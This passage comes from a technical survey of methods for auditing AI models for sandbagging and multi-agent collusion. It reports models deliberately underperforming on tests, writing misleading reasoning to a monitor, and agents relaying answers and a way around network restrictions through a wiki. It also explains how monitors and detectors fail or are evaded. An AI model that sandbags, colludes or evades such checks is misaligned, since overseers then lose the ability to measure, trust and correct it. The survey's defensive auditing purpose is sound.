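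Deployed watermarks are also a new source of false alarms for auditors. An auditor who saw the matching patterns in Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, but didn't know about Anthropic's watermark, could easily have concluded that the two models had adopted a shared code.

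## Testing for sandbagging

Auditors can also query a model to test it for sandbagging, but they usually have no baseline for what it would score without sandbagging. They therefore look at which questions the model misses, which wrong answers it gives, and how its results change when the wording or the stakes change.

### Scores below chance

Psychologists face a similar problem with malingering, when people fake memory loss or disability. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a man accused of theft who answered "I do not know" even to single-digit sums. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The man chose the wrong set every time, more than ten times in a row. Someone who couldn't tell would be right about half the time, and would get ten in a row wrong only once in 1,024 attempts.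 The man had to know the right answers to be wrong so consistently.

The same reasoning applies to a model that takes a multiple-choice test. Suppose the test has 100 questions with four options each. A model that guesses gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The probability that it gets $k$ or fewer right is

$$P(X\le k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{100}{i}\,0.25^{\,i}\,0.75^{\,100-i}$$

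Flagging scores of $k$ or less gives a false-alarm rate of 1.1% for $k=15$ and 0.5% for $k=14$, so an auditor who wants a rate of at most 1% should flag scores of 14 or less.

Suppose the model knows 60 of the answers. If it deliberately gets all 60 wrong and guesses the rest, it will score about 10, and the test will detect this about 95% of the time. If it gets only half of the 60 wrong, it will score about 40, and the test will almost never detect it. In *AI Sandbagging*, Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that instructions or training could make models target specific scores on a capability test.

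A short test may be unable to flag any score as significantly below chance. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, note that the lower threshold depends on the balance between the number of questions and the number of options. With ten options, a model guessing at random gets all 20 questions wrong 12% of the time, and even a score of zero isn't significant at the 1% level until the test has 44 questions.

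A model can also score below chance without knowing the answers. If the wrong options include a popular misconception, the model may pick it more often than random guessing would. A model that always answers C will score below chance if C is rarely correct, although the auditor can prevent this by shuffling the options.

Even among people, the forced-choice test misses many who fake an impairment. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the test detects 40% to 60% of fakers and correctly clears about 95% of genuine cases. About 40% of fakers deliberately choose wrong answers, but 45% to 50% mix right and wrong answers to look as if they are guessing.

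Orthey and colleagues looked for signs of this mixing by asking people to fake red-green color blindness on a 100-question test and comparing them with simulated guessers. The number of correct answers didn't separate the two groups (AUROC 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). The number of switches between right and wrong answers did somewhat better, at 0.69, because people who try to look random switch too often. But in a second version of the test, which varied how faint the colors were, counting switches was not significantly better than chance. A language model may also be better than people at looking random, because if it gives several options similar probabilities, the sampler picks among them at random.

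*A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls below-chance scores the best indicator of malingering and reports that researchers have tried to keep false positives at 10% or less. An auditor who expects sandbagging to be rare would need a much lower false-positive rate.

Cacioli tried below-chance testing on Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model was told to underperform deliberately, then answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Cacioli planned to continue with the method if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the chance rate of 10%. None did. The lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama on law.

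Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction to underperform, giving the same answers as under honest instructions to most questions. But they could avoid right answers. When Cacioli asked them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Phi fell below chance in all four subjects and Qwen in three, with scores as low as 2.4%. Llama followed the instruction to underperform, but it mostly switched to a few answer letters instead of systematically avoiding the right answers, so its score fell towards chance and not below it.

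### Skewed answer positions

Letter preferences might therefore be a better signal for a model like Llama. The usual measure is normalized entropy, which is the entropy of the answer letters divided by its maximum possible value.

In the first study, the options always appeared in the same order, so the questions might have caused the clustering. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,000 questions. Each model answered them under honest and sandbagging instructions, first with the options in their original order and then with the order rotated, for a total of 24,000 trials. Rotation moves all the options along by the same number of places, so each answer gets a new letter. The table shows the results for the original order.

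| Model | Entropy, honest | Entropy, told to underperform | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, told to underperform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.972 | 0.681 | 38.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.969 | 0.974 | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.988 | 0.983 | 43.0% | 40.5% |

Cacioli decided in advance to analyze only models whose entropy fell below 0.90 and whose accuracy dropped by at least five percentage points. Qwen and Phi again failed to comply, so the main result comes from one model.

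Llama's shift was large. It answered E 51.2% of the time, and its answer letters diverged from an even spread by about 1.06 bits per answer. An auditor who knew what pattern to expect could get ten bits of evidence from about ten answers.

However, the main planned test was ambiguous. If Llama picked purely by letter, it should have kept the same letter after the options rotated. Cacioli required this to happen on more than half the questions, but it happened on only 37.3%. On 19.7%, Llama chose its original answer under the new letter, and on 43.0% it did neither. Another 20,000 trials at temperature 0.7 didn't resolve the ambiguity.

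The overall pattern barely changed, though. Llama answered E 49.9% of the time after the rotation, almost as often as before. Its accuracy was 72.1% when E was correct and 4.3% when A was. It seems to have favored the middle letters without following a fixed rule for each question. Cacioli argues that the 50% threshold was a mistake, because reordering the options changes the model's whole calculation. Cacioli offered this explanation after the result, but the original plan also included the comparison of overall patterns.

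The false-alarm rate is unknown. Qwen and Phi ignored the instruction to underperform and their entropy didn't fall, but that result doesn't show how often harmless conditions lower entropy. Cacioli warns that other high-pressure prompts might lower it. Not knowing the answers might also lower it, since earlier research that Cacioli cites attributes models' letter preferences partly to uncertainty. A model that can't answer a hard virology test might choose one letter too often, so the baseline should include harmless questions that are just as hard.

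Sample size also affects normalized entropy. A model that was equally likely to choose any of the ten letters would average only about 0.89 on 20 questions, because so few answers rarely spread evenly. So the auditor should compare samples of equal size.

Better sandbaggers may show no such skew, because a model that knows the answers could spread its mistakes evenly across the answer letters. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a team at the UK AI Security Institute was surprised by how subtly even the small Llama-3.1-8B could sandbag when told to.

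### Errors that do not track difficulty

Weak models usually do worse on harder questions, but a sandbagger may not reproduce this pattern accurately. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. A weak model answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly, for a total of 60%. A strong model could answer 100% and 80% correctly, but deliberately gets a random third of those wrong. It also scores 60%, but with 67% on the easy questions and 53% on the hard ones.

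Malingerers make a similar mistake. Orthey and colleagues describe a study by Frederick and Foster in which malingerers scored below chance on easy questions and moved towards chance on harder ones. In another case, a patient had to recognize a five-digit number after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. The task was so easy that a five-year-old scored above chance at every delay. The patient scored at chance after five seconds and below chance after the longer delays, apparently because he expected longer delays to make the task seem harder.

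An auditor needs to know how hard each question is for models, which may differ from how hard people find it. The auditor can estimate this by giving the questions to several weaker models. Even then, a model that isn't sandbagging could have an unusual pattern of errors because its training covered some topics much better than others.

Another approach is to ask the same question in different ways. *Same Question, Different Lies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that a model that lacks an ability makes similar mistakes each time, while a model that fakes ignorance has to choose how to look weak each time, so its answers may be inconsistent. The method, called Cross-Context Consistency, converts the replies into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and averages the distances between them. It needs no access to the model's weights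 and no examples of sandbagging.

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that this kind of check detected 67% of sandbagging at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An alarm was therefore about 13 times as likely for sandbagging as for honest replies. An alarm is useful evidence of sandbagging, but far from proof if sandbagging is rare. A high sampling temperature could also cause false alarms by making honest replies less consistent.

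They also showed that a test can seem to work when it doesn't. A lie detector trained on embeddings caught 89% of deceptive texts when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to tell the models apart. A second method, in which a trusted model rates how suspicious each answer looks, tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, so it would rate any weak model as suspicious too.

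Auditors can also vary the wording of questions to check whether a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. *Playing dumb* describes a set of biosecurity questions in two versions, one that reads like a test and one that reads like an ordinary user's question. When the system prompt told frontier models to sandbag, their accuracy differed between the versions by more than 50%. For a model that hasn't been told to sandbag, auditors would first need to know how much a change from formal to casual wording normally affects accuracy.

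### Likelihood-ratio tests on a series of scores

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) looks for sandbagging in the order of a model's scores. A bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choices with uncertain rewards. In this one, an agent picks one of five actions in each of 50 test rounds. Every action can produce scores from 0 (safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous), but the actions' average scores range from 2.4 to 78.4. The agent's goal is to get high scores, but the evaluators shut it down if its total reaches a safety threshold during the test. Otherwise, it can act freely for many more rounds.

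Dyer and colleagues calculated the best strategy for such an agent. It often chooses less dangerous actions during the test to stay below the threshold, which is sandbagging. They compared this strategy with an incompetent agent that always takes the least dangerous action. With high values pointing to sandbagging, the likelihood ratio for a series of scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ is

$$\Lambda=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(r_t\mid\text{sandbagger's action in round }t)}{P(r_t\mid\text{least dangerous action})}$$

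For example, the most dangerous action has a 75% chance of scoring 90, and the least dangerous one has a 1% chance. In a round where the sandbagger would choose the most dangerous action, a score of 90 therefore multiplies the ratio by 75, and a score of 0 divides it by 95.

As in the search for hidden messages, no other test does better than this one if the auditor knows both agents' strategies exactly. In simulations with a threshold of 500 points, the test separated sandbagging agents from incompetent ones almost perfectly. With a threshold of 100, it became almost useless once the agent expected 100 free rounds after the test. The stricter threshold forces the sandbagger to take the least dangerous action nearly all the time, so it behaves just like the incompetent agent. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping agents unaware of how strict the threshold is and of any long period of freedom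 after the test.

These are simulations of idealized agents. A real auditor doesn't know a model's sandbagging strategy, and an honest model of middling ability would match neither hypothesis. Dyer and colleagues also acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and sandbag differently.

### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

The most realistic test so far is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of auditors had to find out which ones were sandbagging, without knowing how many were. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of them odd habits to mislead the auditors.

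The red team also chose the tasks, which covered reasoning, programming, hacking challenges, difficult science questions and tic-tac-toe. The auditors could compare each model with a trusted copy of Llama-3.1-8B but not with the other four. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activations. In the second, they had another 80 and could also train the models.

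To win, the auditors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each harmless model, and present clear evidence. The table shows their estimates.

| Model | What it was | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
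| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

Without training access, the auditors classified only Oak correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their success with Oak was partly luck, because they were more suspicious of its reasoning results, where it wasn't sandbagging, than of its hacking results, where it was. With training access, they classified Cedar and Maple correctly but changed their minds about Oak, so they got two out of five right.

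Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates to meet the winning conditions. Five models are also too few to measure an error rate, since someone who flipped a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time. The reasons for the mistakes are more informative than the score.

The clearest case is Yew, which was the auditors' own trusted model with padding. They still found its behavior suspicious, such as when it repeated commands that had already failed. They expected a larger model to be more capable, so ordinary weakness looked deliberate. An automated transcript analysis tool even flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on the science questions as suspicious, because a score so close to half might be a calculated attempt to look average.

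The auditors found no sign of sandbagging in Cedar's transcripts because its mistakes closely resembled those of a genuinely weaker model. The same problem would affect any test in this section that compares a model's mistakes with a weak model's, including tests based on answer letters or question difficulty.

Prompting misled the auditors too. They tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements, but Cedar improved less than Yew and the trusted model did. Harmless models also differed in which prompts they responded to, so the trusted model was a poor baseline for the others. Detectors based on the models' internal activations flagged Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

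The auditors did much better in an earlier trial game. They caught one of two sandbaggers, were moderately suspicious of the other, and flagged none of the harmless models. Those models had no distracting habits, and at least one sandbagger had been trained on examples of a model following instructions to underperform, so it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Methods that work on models told to sandbag may therefore fail on models trained to imitate a weaker one.

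### Fine-tuning as a test

In the second phase, the auditors relied mainly on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples. For each task, they took one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem correctly and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. They then measured how much the suspect model's score on the task improved.

One example can't teach a model graduate-level science, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. Learning to imitate a weaker model had changed Cedar's answers without removing its knowledge, and a little training reversed the change. Cedar improved most on the tasks where it had sandbagged most. The auditors didn't have time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Sandbagging had lowered Oak's score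 by only about 13 points, so an improvement after training may be much larger than the amount of sandbagging.

Harmless models can also perform below their ability, perhaps because they misread the answer format or stop too early. Baobab improved by 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted model by 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. The auditors also kept the version of each model from its highest-scoring stage of training, which tends to inflate the improvement for every model.

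An improvement after fine-tuning is good evidence that a model had unused ability, but much weaker evidence that it was sandbagging. The evidence for sandbagging is stronger if harmless models rarely improve as much on the same task. An auditor could first measure how often they do by fine-tuning several harmless models. This comparison would be misleading if those models were already performing at their best and the suspect model's developer had failed to bring out its full ability.

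Taylor and colleagues looked for better ways to separate the two explanations. They trained models on one task and tested them on another, hoping that only sandbaggers would also improve on the second. Training on a science transcript raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points. But the trusted model also improved by 10 points on a reasoning task after training on a programming transcript, and Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task, hardly improved. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore the sandbaggers' performance either.

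They also tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt sandbagging more than it damages the underlying ability. In models told to sandbag, the best noisy version typically scored about twice as high as the original. The best noisy versions of Cedar and Oak averaged only 9% higher scores than the originals on tasks where the models sandbagged, and 4% higher on tasks where they performed well. Taylor and colleagues concluded that with more time the auditors would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew, but some false alarms, especially about Baobab, would have been hard to avoid.

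The AI Security Institute tested ten methods and describes the results as mixed. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning models to remove any sandbagging before a dangerous-capability test, whether or not anyone has detected it. Developers can do this without knowing why a model underperformed. The resulting score is a better guide to what the model can do, but developers can't use it to determine whether the model was trying to deceive them.

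Fine-tuning might also work less well on other sandbaggers. Cedar and Oak came from the same original model, and models trained to imitate a weaker model may be easier to restore than models that sandbag to protect a goal. A model could perform well whenever it recognizes that it is in training and continue to sandbag elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct examples to train on.

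### Models that reason openly about underperforming

One reply to these pessimistic results is that the red team made the auditors' job unusually hard. Cedar and Oak had learned when and how to underperform, so they didn't need to think about it. A model without such training might have to work out that it is taking a dangerous-capability test, which questions to miss, and how to make its mistakes believable. If it writes this reasoning down, a monitor can read it. Taylor and colleagues accept much of this argument. They think today's models probably couldn't reliably sandbag without being detected unless specifically trained to, though they offer no strong assurances.

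The trial game gives the reply some support, since the sandbagger that had learned from instructions to underperform was easier to catch. But a model can also write misleading reasoning. Cacioli cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which frontier models made up false explanations and sandbagged covertly 16% to 36% of the time, even though a monitor read their reasoning. Newer models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, which weakens the reply further. Finding a written plan to fail a test would therefore be strong evidence of sandbagging, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the model is honest.

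Asking the model directly is even less reliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, which had no sandbagging training, falsely answered yes to three, including one about hacking tasks. Llama-3.1-8B did so on six. Google's Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made no false confessions. A confession is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor knows how often comparable harmless models confess.

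A more promising approach is to give the model a reason to sandbag on a task where its ability is easy to measure. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses harmless data-analysis questions but tells the model that they test whether it could falsify research. It also tells the model that it has already answered ten questions correctly, and that models with more than ten correct answers will undergo training that significantly reduces their capabilities. The aim is to learn whether a model is willing to sandbag at all, not whether it did so on a particular test of dangerous capabilities.

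An auditor can ask a model the same questions with and without a warning that success will have bad consequences for it, then compare the scores. A long or alarming prompt might also distract an honest model, so a third set of questions should carry an equally long warning that gives no reason to fail. If accuracy falls only when the model has a reason to fail, weakness and distraction are poor explanations. The test would still miss a model that is willing to sandbag but doesn't believe the warning or recognizes the setup as a test of its honesty.

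## Testing for collusion between models

Colluding agents, such as two that take turns bidding low, can pass every test run on one model at a time. An auditor therefore has to test whether one agent's actions depend on another's and, if they do, find out why.

### Messages and later actions

Suppose agent A posts a list before each of 100 auctions and agent B then bids. A starts 50 lists with hyphens and 50 with asterisks. B bids low after 35 of the hyphen lists but after only 15 of the asterisk lists. Mutual information measures how much A's formatting reveals about B's bids:

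$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here it is 0.12 bits. In a sample this size, independent agents would score about 0.007 bits on average. In a permutation test that shuffles B's bids among the 100 auctions, only about one shuffle in 8,000 gives 0.12 bits or more.

This test assumes that the auctions are interchangeable, which is false if something else influences both agents. Suppose steel is cheap in half the auctions, and two honest agents each bid low 90% of the time when it is cheap and 10% of the time when it is expensive. Their bids share 0.32 bits of mutual information, more than twice as much as in the first example, although they haven't communicated. Shuffling only among auctions with the same steel price fixes this, because the two agents' bids are independent at any one price.

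The auditor may not know about every shared influence. If the auditor can rerun the agents, a better control is to repeat the same auctions many times with the channel between them cut. The agents still have the same models, instructions and market data, so these runs show how much dependence arises without messages. If the connected pair scores higher than almost all of the controls, shared models and shared data are poor explanations. This control would miss agents that follow a plan agreed in advance, since they would collude with or without the channel.

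Any remaining dependence may be legitimate. For example, agents that divide up work are supposed to react when another agent writes that it will take a task.

### Fifty agents, 1,225 pairs

With 50 agents, there are $50\times49/2=1{,}225$ pairs to test. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test will flag about 12 harmless pairs by chance. If one pair is colluding and the test catches it, the auditor has about 13 flagged pairs and no way to tell which one is colluding.

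Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 1% requires a p-value below about 0.000008 for each pair. The hyphen example, at about 0.00012, would not pass, but the same pattern over about 140 auctions would. The test also needs at least 122,499 shuffles per pair, because a permutation test with $B$ shuffles can't give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$. Another method takes less compute: find the highest-scoring pair in each control run and set the threshold from those maximums. This also accounts for overlap between pairs, since one erratic agent appears in 49 of them.

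Testing agents in pairs can miss collusion among three or more. Suppose three agents each bid low half the time, but the number of low bids is always even. Any two agents look independent, but their bids determine the third. Fifty agents form 19,600 groups of three, so searching for such patterns requires a much stricter significance threshold. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* examined models' internal activations instead of their outputs, compared group statistics, and found none that was best for every model and task.

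### A faulty test of a real incident

In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board. They shared answers to timed research tasks and a way around their network restrictions. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested the public logs for coordination. It counted how many pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours came from two different agents, then compared that number with the counts from 2,000 shuffles of the agents' names.

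The first version of the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles allow. But the program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. The count of cross-agent pairs in the unshuffled data was therefore the highest possible, and the result was bound to look significant. Murtuza noticed the mistake because that count equaled the total number of pairs.

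In the corrected test, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs, or 89%, came from different agents, significantly fewer than expected by chance, because agents often edited the same page several times in a row. Yet the agents had certainly coordinated. About 32% of edits contained phrases typical of the message relay, such as "relay", "cohort" and references to task rounds. Murtuza found these phrases by reading the posts, after a first list of general words such as "message" and "reply" had matched only 33 edits. Even when collusion is common, a general test of dependence can therefore give the opposite of the result collusion would produce, if some ordinary habit affects the statistic more.

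### A detector for populations of agents

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* proposes a detector for agents that belong to different companies, where no one can inspect all the models. The detector uses messages, tool calls and their timing, possibly from only some of the agents. Its main signal is mutual information between agents' outputs and outcomes, such as who wins an auction, across repeated runs. It also checks word frequencies, timing and patterns of tool use, and runs a permutation test on the agents' identities:

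$$z=\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $g$ measures how agents' identities relate to outcomes, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation after the identities are shuffled. A classifier combines all the signals into one score. The threshold for that score is set on harmless control runs to give a false-alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%.

The identity test assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but a supplier with lower costs will win more auctions without colluding. The control runs need to include such differences, or the detector will have more false alarms than intended.

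The paper also describes how to test the detector against colluders that adapt. After each round, a program rewrites the colluders' code and keeps changes that lower the detector's score, as long as enough of the message still gets through. The paper has no measured results yet. It labels all the numbers in its results tables as illustrative placeholders, including a detection rate that falls from 95% to 29% over eight rounds of adaptation, so they are not evidence of how well the detector works.

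The paper's theoretical limit doesn't depend on those numbers. Like Cachin's bound, it uses the KL divergence $D$ between honest and colluding records, here measured with natural logarithms, to limit the detection rate $d$ at a given false-alarm rate $f$:

$$d\le f+\sqrt{D/2}$$

With $D=0.005$, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect at most 6% of colluding records. Colluders may need only one to three bits a round to signal who should win. They can also spread a message over several sessions, which is another reason to pool an agent's records.

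### Detection rates in simulated committees

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, measured detection rates. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, one or more agents had secret instructions to push the option the evidence didn't support. The 1,900 harmless runs included agents that coordinated honestly in private and agents that received the collusion instructions but refused. The table shows how many attempts each monitor caught before the vote, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

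| What the monitor used | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 20% |
| A text classifier trained on the agents' messages | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B, asked who was secretly coordinating | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, asked the same | 25% |
| The position each agent argued for in public | 5% |

In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote, so the conversation contained little evidence of collusion. If one committee in 1,000 were colluding, even the best of these monitors would be right in only about 2% of its alarms.

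The monitors appeared to perform much better after the vote, but this was misleading. Mohsin and Rahman counted collusion as successful only if every colluder voted for the target option, so the label depended on the votes. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for that option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

The results also depended on which harmless agents the colluders were compared with. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size separated colluders from ordinary agents fairly well (AUROC 0.883). It could barely separate colluders from agents that had received the same instructions and refused them (0.542). A detector tested only against ordinary agents may therefore be detecting the effects of an unusual prompt rather than collusion.

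Detectors that read internal activations do better, but they have the same weakness. Mohsin and Rahman's best one caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote. When they removed the secret instructions and private messages from the text the model processed, its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Collusion may be even harder to detect among agents that use different models. In simulated auctions, the activation-based monitor in *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.854 for such groups, compared with 0.993 when all agents used the same model.

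In an experiment cited by Mohsin and Rahman, Das and colleagues warned colluding models that a detector was reading their activations. The detector then caught fewer of them at a fixed threshold, although its AUROC barely changed.

### The Colosseum audit

*Colosseum* measures what agents gain as well as what they write. Its agents share a task, such as dividing up software tickets, and are supposed to maximize the team's score. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs of the same task that had no such channel. They did this ten times for each of 19 models.

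An agent's regret is how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The *coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret, so a positive number means the pair came closer to their best possible result than the others did. A language model also rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

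With the private channel, the collusion rating rose by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no clear effect on what the pair gained. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is about what chance would produce. When the researchers told the pair to maximize their joint score, the advantage rose in 15 of 19, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

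The higher rating is weak evidence of collusion by itself. In one private message that *Colosseum* presents as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. The rating may also have risen partly because private conversations look suspicious. *Colosseum* can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel to talk on. In other cases, agents planned in their messages to collude but often chose actions that didn't help them do it.

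For one model, GPT-4.1-mini, the researchers increased the number of runs to 50 and did find a higher coalition advantage with the private channel (one-sided p = 0.02). They call this exploratory because they chose the model for its high advantage in the first runs. The average increase was only 0.29 standard deviations, so at a 1% false-alarm rate, a test based on the advantage would catch roughly 2% of single runs with the channel, even if each had a matched control. An audit like this can show that a private channel changes behavior on average, but it would rarely identify the runs where this happened.

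### Shared mistakes

Agents often make the same choices because their models are similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus the 33% expected from independent guessing. For a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

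Suppose an auditor compares two honest agents on 40 questions that both got wrong. If they gave the same wrong answer on 24 of them, the typical 60% for a pair of models, a test that assumes independent guessing gives a p-value of about 0.0005. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the agents were copying from each other.

Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same developer or architecture, but also between more accurate models in general. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

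Agreement can also be much higher on some questions than others. On a test of Colombian law, models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a question on which all 37 models tested chose the same one of nine wrong options. Models can all choose the same wrong answer because it is plausible, so the auditor should compare suspected colluders with other models on the same questions.

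### High prices without messages

Pricing agents can also reach high prices without exchanging messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of language models set prices in a simulated market. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and had instructions to maximize long-term profit, with no suggestion that it should cooperate. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. A later version of the experiment with GPT-5.2 gave the same result.

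Fish and colleagues also found that reasoning about price wars led agents to charge more. Agents whose written reasoning mentioned avoiding price wars set higher prices, and inserting such reasoning into other runs raised prices there too. Prices were also higher when the instructions repeated the goal of long-term profit than when they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. An auditor who found two agents raising prices together might suspect a hidden message when a sentence in their prompts was the cause.

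The way a company connects a model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they saw the raw history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Agents that received summaries and only occasionally updated a range of possible prices moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Two copies of UCB, a standard learning algorithm that doesn't use a language model, kept prices near the maximum, although prices became competitive with most of the other algorithms tested.

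The higher prices in all of these cases harm customers, but they are not evidence of a hidden message. The same is true when agents divide a market between them, as language models did in the simulated competition in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

### What competition authorities do with price screens

Competition authorities have long faced the same problem with human cartels. They use screens, statistical tests that flag suspicious prices or bids. One of the best known is the variance screen, which looks for prices that change unusually little, because a cartel that has agreed on a price has less reason to adjust it when costs change.

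Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues found that after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices rose by more than 200%. They then looked for groups of gas stations with unusually stable prices around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002, and found none. The bid-rigging result shows that a screen for unusually stable prices would have responded to one known cartel. The Louisville result suggests that the screen raises few false alarms, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows whether there was a cartel to find.

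Stable prices also have innocent causes, such as stable costs or long contracts. *The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) calls false positives one of the main problems with screens and argues that combining several screens reduces them. Combining screens helps less when they make the same mistakes. If two screens each flag 5% of competitive markets and their errors are independent, requiring both to flag a market lowers the false positive rate to 0.25%. If stable costs trigger both, the rate could stay at 5%. Requiring both also means missing any cartel that only one of them detects.

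Competition Policy International's *Developments in Cartel Screening* warns that a screen may also fail when authorities use it in a setting it wasn't designed for. AI pricing agents could be such a setting. An honest agent that follows a fixed rule may have very stable prices. But Bichler and colleagues saw markets in which one agent set a high price, another regularly undercut it, and the first sometimes cut its price briefly to win sales. Both agents could keep their prices above cost, but a variance screen might miss this because the prices kept moving.

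Colluders who know about a screen can also try to evade it, for example by adding small random changes to their prices. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor therefore say in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* that a good screen should be costly to evade even when cartels know how it works. A cartel loses little money by making random price changes that don't affect who wins. It would lose much more by giving up its high price, but a screen for high prices needs an estimate of the competitive price, which is difficult to make because firms' costs are hard to observe.

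According to *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (Pachnou and Westrik, 2022), authorities mostly use screens to decide whether to open an investigation or which cases to examine first. A screen can't establish that firms made an agreement, because firms that watch and follow each other's prices can produce the same pattern without one. Arve and colleagues argue that under EU law, a screen could justify a dawn raid, an unannounced search of a company's offices for evidence of an agreement.

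## Following up an anomaly

An anomaly in a model's output is a reason to investigate, like a pricing pattern flagged by a screen for cartels. The investigator checks that the anomaly is real, looks for harmless causes, and then runs a test that should come out differently if the behavior is covert.

### Reproducing it and checking harmless causes

The auditor should first rerun the same test, with the same threshold, on new output. The output that raised the alarm can't confirm it, because the auditor noticed that output only because it was unusual. If one of twenty tests at a 5% false-alarm rate raised an alarm by chance, that test has only a 5% chance of doing so again on new output. The auditor should also save the original output, settings and any recorded probabilities, because the cause may soon disappear. On some Claude models, the bug behind the stray Thai characters lasted only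 four days.

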